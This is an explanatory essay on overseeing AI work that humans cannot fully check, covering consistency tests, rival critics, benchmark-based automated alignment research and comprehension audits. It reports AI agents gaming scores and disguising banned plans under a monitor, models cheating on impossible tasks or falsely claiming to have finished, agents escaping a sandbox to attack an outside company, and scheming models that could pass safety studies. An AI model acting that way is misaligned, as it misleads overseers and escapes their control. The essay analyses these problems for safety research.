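### Testing what every correct answer must satisfy

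A judge who doesn't know the right answer to a question may still know how it should relate to the answer to another question. The judge asks both questions and checks whether the answers relate that way. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

Donaldson gives an example with databases. A tester asks for all rows of a table, then for the rows where a column is greater than 5, those where it isn't, and those where the value is missing. Every row belongs to exactly one of these three groups, so together they must equal the whole table. If they don't, the database has a bug, which the tester can detect without knowing what the table contains.

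His group applied the same idea to the compilers that translate graphics programs for a particular device. The rules for these programs allow small rounding differences, so there is no single correct picture to compare with. The group changed each program in ways that shouldn't affect the picture and looked for visible differences on the same device. They found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver they tested.

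The hospital manager could shuffle the lists, swap the two hospitals, or run the program again on its own output, and the result should stay the same each time. The program passes all these tests because it merges the twins every time. Consistency tests find errors that appear or disappear when the question changes, but miss errors that the program always makes. They also require the judge to know which relations should hold. A stronger model can suggest relations, but the judge then has to decide whether they are true and whether they test anything important.

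### Splitting the task into parts

If an output is too hard to assess as a whole, the judge can have the model divide it into parts and briefly describe each one. The judge can then check each part against its description and check that the parts together produce the answer. The pipeline that turned an agent's log into small questions worked this way.

A system can be wrong even when each of its parts is right. One part of the hospital's program shortens first names to initials, as its description says. Another merges records with the same first name, surname and date of birth, which sounds sensible. The manager approves both. But the second part receives initials where its author expected full first names, so it can merge the records of different people. Similarly, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof may each be correct, but the proof doesn't verify the paper.

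Errors in checking also add up. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct parts, it will reject about 64% of correct outputs that have 50 parts. And a model can hide a fault by dividing its output so that no single part contains it.

### Rewarding a rival for finding the fault

The critics that helped weak judges with code and puzzles told them where to look. A judge can reward a rival model for doing the same. The rival reads the output and submits a specific fault with evidence, the generator replies, and the judge rules on that one point. In the hospital example, the rival would submit two records for twins, and the manager would only have to run them.

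Marro and colleagues build their proposal on this procedure. They count an answer as correct if no rival has produced an error that a judge can confirm. This only works in subjects where a wrong answer contains a local fault, such as a counterexample or an invalid step, that a judge can check without understanding the whole answer.

In a test of this method, eight models each wrote a question and its answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other models could challenge that answer. If no challenge succeeded, the others answered the question, and the model that wrote it either accepted or challenged each answer. A panel of the remaining models ruled on each challenge, and people decided when the panel disagreed. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' scores on established mathematics competitions.

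The researchers challenged about 620 answers. The panel unanimously upheld 566 challenges and rejected ten, and 44 went to people. The researchers accepted another 1,201 answers without a challenge, so only a single model, sometimes a weak one, had acted as critic for those. To estimate how many errors remained, they had GPT-5.4 compare surviving answers to the same question. Of 3,779 pairs, 4.23% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. For pairs of answers from the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. But these rates probably miss many errors, because two models can make the same mistake, and two answers to a request for a proof can agree even if both proofs are faulty.

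Models as weak as GPT-3.5 also replaced the human judges in a test of whether a weak judge would be enough. The ranking stayed almost the same, but people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 cases behind it, so replacing them could hardly have changed it.

GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's critiques, even though GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly. The F1 scores published alongside the 95.3% figure suggest that it covers almost only critiques alleging an error. If so, GPT-3.5 was usually right when it claimed to have found a mistake, but the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes it missed.

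The questions weren't too hard for the strong models either, since the four strongest answered about 97 to 99% of them correctly by GPT-5.4's assessment. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study superhuman answers directly and use weak models as a stand-in. They also say that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer right, and that a stronger critic may later refute it.

A rival's silence is evidence that there is no fault only if the rival could have found one and had a reason to report it. A judge can test the rival's ability using planted errors, with the same limits as before. Incentives are harder to test. Two copies of one model might avoid reporting each other's faults, and a rival that is rewarded for every fault may report many trivial ones. The protocol counts a critique of minor issues as a loss for the critic.

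### Turning the claim into a prediction

A judge who can't assess an argument can sometimes wait for the outcome, as with a forecast of inflation. The model states what will happen by a given date if its claim is right, and the judge decides in advance what would count as failure.

Suppose a model claims that a particular software library is causing a server to run out of memory, and predicts that memory use will stop growing within a day of replacing the library. An office manager could check whether the prediction comes true. But replacing the library also restarts the server, which clears its memory and may stop the growth for a day whatever the cause. If the prediction comes true 90% of the time when the claim is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, its success multiplies the odds that the claim is right by only 1.125. Designing a good check requires knowing what would happen if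 the claim were false, which is the kind of knowledge the judge lacks. A model could therefore win the judge's approval with predictions that would come true either way.

Waiting also means acting on the output before anyone knows whether it is right. For the merged patient list, the outcome that reveals an error may be a doctor giving Alice the wrong drug. The hospital could check more safely by keeping the old lists in use and phoning 300 patients with merged records to ask whether the details are theirs. This tests the result without any knowledge of the matching rule. But if one merged record in 1,000 combines two people, 300 calls have only about a 26% chance of finding one.

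## Whether checkable tasks cover the oversight that alignment needs

The hospital manager could phone patients and ask whether a merged record was theirs. Some questions about advanced AI systems are that easy to check, but others aren't. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and someone has to judge its results before a developer relies on a new model. This overseer must decide whether the research is sound, whether the model is honest, whether a safety assessment is calibrated, and whether a plan the model proposes will do harm later. Tools can settle part of each question.

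| Question | What a tool can settle | What remains a matter of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the research sound? | Whether the code runs, the statistics are right and the result repeats | Whether the experiment bears on the model people are worried about |
| Is the model honest? | Whether its answers match known facts, and whether they change under pressure | Whether it is honest about things only it knows, or when it expects no test |
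| Is the safety assessment calibrated? | Whether the cited results exist and the arithmetic is right | How much the results depend on one another, and what they miss |
| Will the plan do harm later? | What happens in a simulation or a small trial | What happens after people can no longer reverse it |

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 5% of the days when she gives a 5% chance of rain, and anyone can check this after a few hundred forecasts. A safety assessment of a new model can't be checked this way because it is a single forecast, and a serious error may leave no chance to make another.

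### The case for optimism

In his talk on supervising AI, Leike also said he thinks evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including academic research such as alignment research. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and people can choose a phone they could never build. But a match has rules that settle who won, and a buyer is the authority on which phone she prefers. Neither rules nor anyone's preferences settle how a future model will behave. Leike himself doubted that people have a good way to work out which economic policies are good.

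For work that people can't judge alone, he proposed building up in levels. At level one, people judge a task unaided. At level two, they judge it with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, such as a model that finds bugs for a person to confirm. Level three uses level-two assistants, and so on. Alignment research is at level two if a person could confirm its flaws once somebody pointed them out, and he agreed with a listener that this level alone would help a lot. He didn't know how to tell which level a task belongs to. A model might be better than its overseers at telling a task's level, and misbehave only on tasks above the level they can check.

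Leike also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble even without AI, because others would have to come up with a good idea themselves before they could be convinced of it. This is a fair point about research by people, who mostly try to be right. Leike conceded, though, that an AI would have an incentive to write proposals that look good but contain flaws people struggle to find.

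The odds calculation from the first section shows why the incentive matters. Suppose 5% of proposals are correct, and reviewers accept every correct proposal and one in 20 flawed ones. About half of the accepted proposals are then correct. If training teaches the model to write flawed proposals that reviewers accept half the time, that share falls to about 10%, even though reviewers still accept every correct proposal.

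In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people evaluate it, and he is optimistic about some kinds and worried about the rest.

- In "number-go-up" work, people look at whether a metric improved. Much research on making AI more capable is like this, and so is reducing how often a model flatters its users.
- In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here, because people have strong methods for checking it.
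- In conceptual research, people have only thought and argument to go on when they have to decide. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it, not by the skill needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions. In alignment, most experiments on models count as normal science, and he thinks they have an advantage over experiments in biology because researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at computer speed. Conceptual work includes spotting new threats, comparing approaches that nobody can test yet, and combining evidence into a case that a model is safe. People persistently disagree about such work, so he expects AI labour to be hardest to evaluate there.

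### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) reports an experiment on the measurable part of alignment. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, flattery, invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

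1. Five agents worked in parallel on one behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
2. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks and posted the score for all five agents to see.

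The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark has closed half of its gap. The evaluator combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 4% on a third, the ordinary average is about 35% and the geometric mean about 22%. If a method fails to improve the result on just one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

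According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. They also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better in almost every case when tested with Petri, a tool in which one model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns. These extra tests make it unlikely that the methods merely fitted the benchmarks.

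The check on side effects was weaker than the summary suggests. Anthropic writes that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. But the evaluator rejected a method only if a score fell by more than chance could explain, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with 200 to 300 questions per test. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

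The comparison with people was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw a score, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. Having a single attempt is especially risky because the score drops to zero if one benchmark fails to improve. The agents' figure is also overstated because it is the best of about 150 attempts per behaviour.

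For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the researchers' six proposals closed 20% on average. It puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat these results as a direct comparison. They see a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine them.

A second monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed that agents cheated in 39. In 26 of those, the agent retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other attempts, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a banned plan. No reported method came from a cheating attempt, but the monitor could detect only cheating that showed in the agents' code, actions or written reasoning.

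In an early test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version, which went through Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

Chen and colleagues chose these ten behaviours partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. Success on all ten therefore doesn't show how many alignment problems can be checked this way. They list failures without benchmarks as a limit on the method, since some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

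### Why the rest is hard to check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues the opposite. It starts from a plan that many in the field find attractive. A developer confirms that its current AI agent isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The developer then uses that agent, along with human researchers, to study the next one, and combines the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the next agent joins the work and helps assess its own successor.

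A scheming agent could sabotage this plan, but Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not scheming. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because everyone would at least know about that failure. They worry instead that people and agents will produce a convincing assessment that is wrong.

Tasks can be divided into crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where success is clear, and fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people find it hard to define a bus but reliably recognise one in a photograph. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement goes wrong systematically, and a safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this second kind.

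One part of oversight is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers cannot give a powerful model the chance to do serious damage and see whether it does, so they test its honesty in staged scenarios, examine its internal workings, or study weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the powerful model.

The other task is combining results that depend on one another. Suppose ten studies test a model for scheming. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model has an even chance of passing each study. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about once in 1,000 times, so an overseer who initially put the probability of scheming at 50% would lower it to about 0.1% after ten passes. Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10%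 chance that the theory is wrong in a way that lets a scheming model pass every study. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%. Passing another hundred studies based on the same theory would barely lower it.

Every study in this example is accurate about what it measured, but the arithmetic that combines them is wrong, and finding the mistake requires knowing that the studies share a theory. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of studies can be dependent even if every pair of them is independent, and that the dependence can change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

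People make these mistakes too. But the researchers expect AI-written work to be harder to check, for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. One might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which gives the test away to the model taking it.
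- Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share errors.
- Agents can write far more than anyone can review, and their arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't follow.

The experiments with model judges support the general idea, because judges caught fewer of a stronger generator's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests with coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This dishonesty was easy to catch because the developers knew the tasks were impossible. The argument concerns tasks where nobody has such knowledge, and for those it remains a prediction.

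### Checks that are unsafe to run

Scientists can often recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then relativity changed their minds. The error lost them time but did not stop them from doing more physics.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains why this kind of correction may not be available for alignment. More direct feedback is often less safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but could kill someone, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but much less informative. Developers who want more capable or profitable AI can get feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe, because bad research ideas eventually lead to poor benchmark scores. The most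 direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned is to deploy it, but if that caused a catastrophe, nobody could learn from the result.

Griffin claims only that alignment might lack tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback, and he thinks much depends on whether researchers can find some. If it does lack them, AI would speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment.

One recent case has elements of both. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It then added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without attacking something off limits. Correcting the problem after the damage worked because the damage was limited.

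### A proof about a model of the system

A proof might establish safety if testing can't. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares the search for mathematical proofs by OpenAI's agents with a July 2026 incident in which some of them broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a mechanical check kept whatever worked.

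The difference lies in the kind of claim being checked. The claim that a theorem has a proof is Σ1, which means a single example establishes it, and a kernel can check that example. The claim that a sandbox has no way out is Π1 because it covers every possible input. One escape refutes it, but no number of failed attempts establishes it. Kang and Kim prove that a better generator doesn't remove this limit. A search that has found nothing looks the same whether no escape exists or the search hasn't reached one yet.

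A proof can cover every input without testing each one. Suppose a program can connect to the internet only when a certain switch is on, the switch starts off, and no instruction can turn it on. Then the program never connects.

But the proof is about a model of the program and its surroundings. Kang and Kim name four conditions that must hold for the proof to apply to the real system. As with any formal proof, the checker must be sound, the underlying theory consistent, and the definition of "safe" the right one. The real system must also be unable to do anything that the model leaves out.

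In July the agents escaped through the package registry, which supplied the environment's software. The sandbox's testers had treated the registry as a way to download packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the testers' assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. The spacecraft designs had the same weakness when a theorem relied on a slightly wrong rule for motion, although in that case nothing was looking for the flaw.

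People can write down a precise claim such as "no program leaves the sandbox," but nobody has a comparable definition of honesty, or of not scheming, that a solver could test against a model's billions of parameters. Proofs can therefore help contain a model and secure the software around it long before they can show what the model is trying to do.

### Training on checkable tasks and hoping it carries over

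One proposed workaround is to train models on tasks that tools can check and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks they can't check. Some people expect this to happen by itself as developers train on a wider range of tasks, and models have become good at some fuzzy work, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably tell good writing from bad, so developers could train on writing directly. That success is therefore little evidence that good judgement will carry over to work where human judgement is unreliable.

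Developers could deliberately choose a checkable task close to the one that matters. Suppose they want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score those predictions. But if the tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether it also learned to design good tests, someone would need to be able to recognise one.

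Carlsmith is more hopeful because researchers can study how skills carry over. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1, see how it does at level 2, and use that as evidence about level 3. This evidence is worthless if the model is deliberately misleading them, so he considers detecting scheming especially important. He suggests similar tests for more conceptual work:

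- Withhold recent string theory from a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce the results.
- Train a model only on data up to a certain date, and score its forecasts of what came next.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, and see whether people who missed them can find them with a model's help.

Some evidence suggests that progress on checkable tasks can carry over to the oversight that alignment needs. Chen and colleagues' fixes worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, in new scenarios and on larger models. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result didn't carry over, so variety in the checkable tasks seems to matter. In an earlier study, announced in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision and, according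 to Anthropic, outperformed human researchers. Both studies show that agents can do good alignment research when they have a score to guide them.

Neither tests whether the agents' judgement is good when they have no score. In the first, a trained model's better behaviour carried over to new tests, but this doesn't show that an agent's research skill would carry over to new kinds of research.

The alternative is to improve the signal by breaking a fuzzy task into parts that people can judge, as debate does. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the parts when they are probabilities that depend on one another.

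They propose experiments similar to sandwiching, and others on research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the answers exist but the model hasn't seen them. Another idea is to have an agent condense hundreds of studies into a few new ones that people would have time to read, designed to carry the same information.

### Testing the people instead of the output

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose checking whether anyone at the developer understands the work. They think the amount of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They quote Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who reported the September bugs in Lean, as writing that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code was growing while reviewers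 commented less per line.

Their proposed audit resembles an oral examination.

1. Independent auditors with access to the developer's code and records choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to catch up.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, those people explain the design, the code, the process and the results. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers.
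4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. At least one person has to be able to answer for each important part.
5. After a fail, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it. Repeated failures can cost a unit its right to release anything.

Auditors can check a random sample of work instead of all of it. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so random audits are better at detecting a general decline than a rare lapse.

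Audits would help most with ordinary faults that nobody noticed because nobody read the work. If the hospital had required its staff to explain how the program matches records, someone might well have thought of twins. But the audit tests whether people understand the work, and they can understand a mistaken argument and still believe it. Bodkin and colleagues also don't expect anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what is generally known in the field, and an overseer worried about scheming needs a fuller explanation than that.

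The rule would also stop some correct work, such as the Yang–Mills proof, which even the physicists who vouched for it didn't claim to understand fully. Holding mathematics to the audit's standard would lose the main advantage of a proof checker. No kernel exists for checking a change to a model's training, and human understanding may be the best check available.

### How much the checkable part covers

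Neither Carlsmith nor Bowkis and colleagues estimate the percentage of alignment oversight that checkable tasks cover. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, but that figure doesn't measure whether anyone can check the work.

Carlsmith comes closest to estimating how much of the work can be checked, and his answer depends on the goal. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts requires no major conceptual advances, and that most of the remaining work is the kind of experiment researchers already do. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence requires a lot of conceptual work. If he is right about the nearer goal, methods that already work in other sciences can check most of the work towards it. Tools alone can check less, because people still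 need to interpret the results.

Bowkis and colleagues disagree, arguing that even work that looks crisp involves judgement calls that affect the safety assessment, such as which behaviours to test for and how to read a conversation with the model. They also consider a longer path, on which each generation of agents assesses the next until people can no longer follow the arguments. The two sides disagree partly because one is looking further ahead.

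Carlsmith, too, thinks that a safety case for his nearer goal is partly conceptual, because as the last step someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He hopes that people can do this without much help from AI. If they can't, the size of the checkable share matters less than it seems. Suppose tools could check 95% of the work, and the decision to deploy a model depended on the other 5%. Doing the 95% a hundred times faster would make that decision safer only if some of that work went into finding out how well people, and the models that help them, judge the other 5%.
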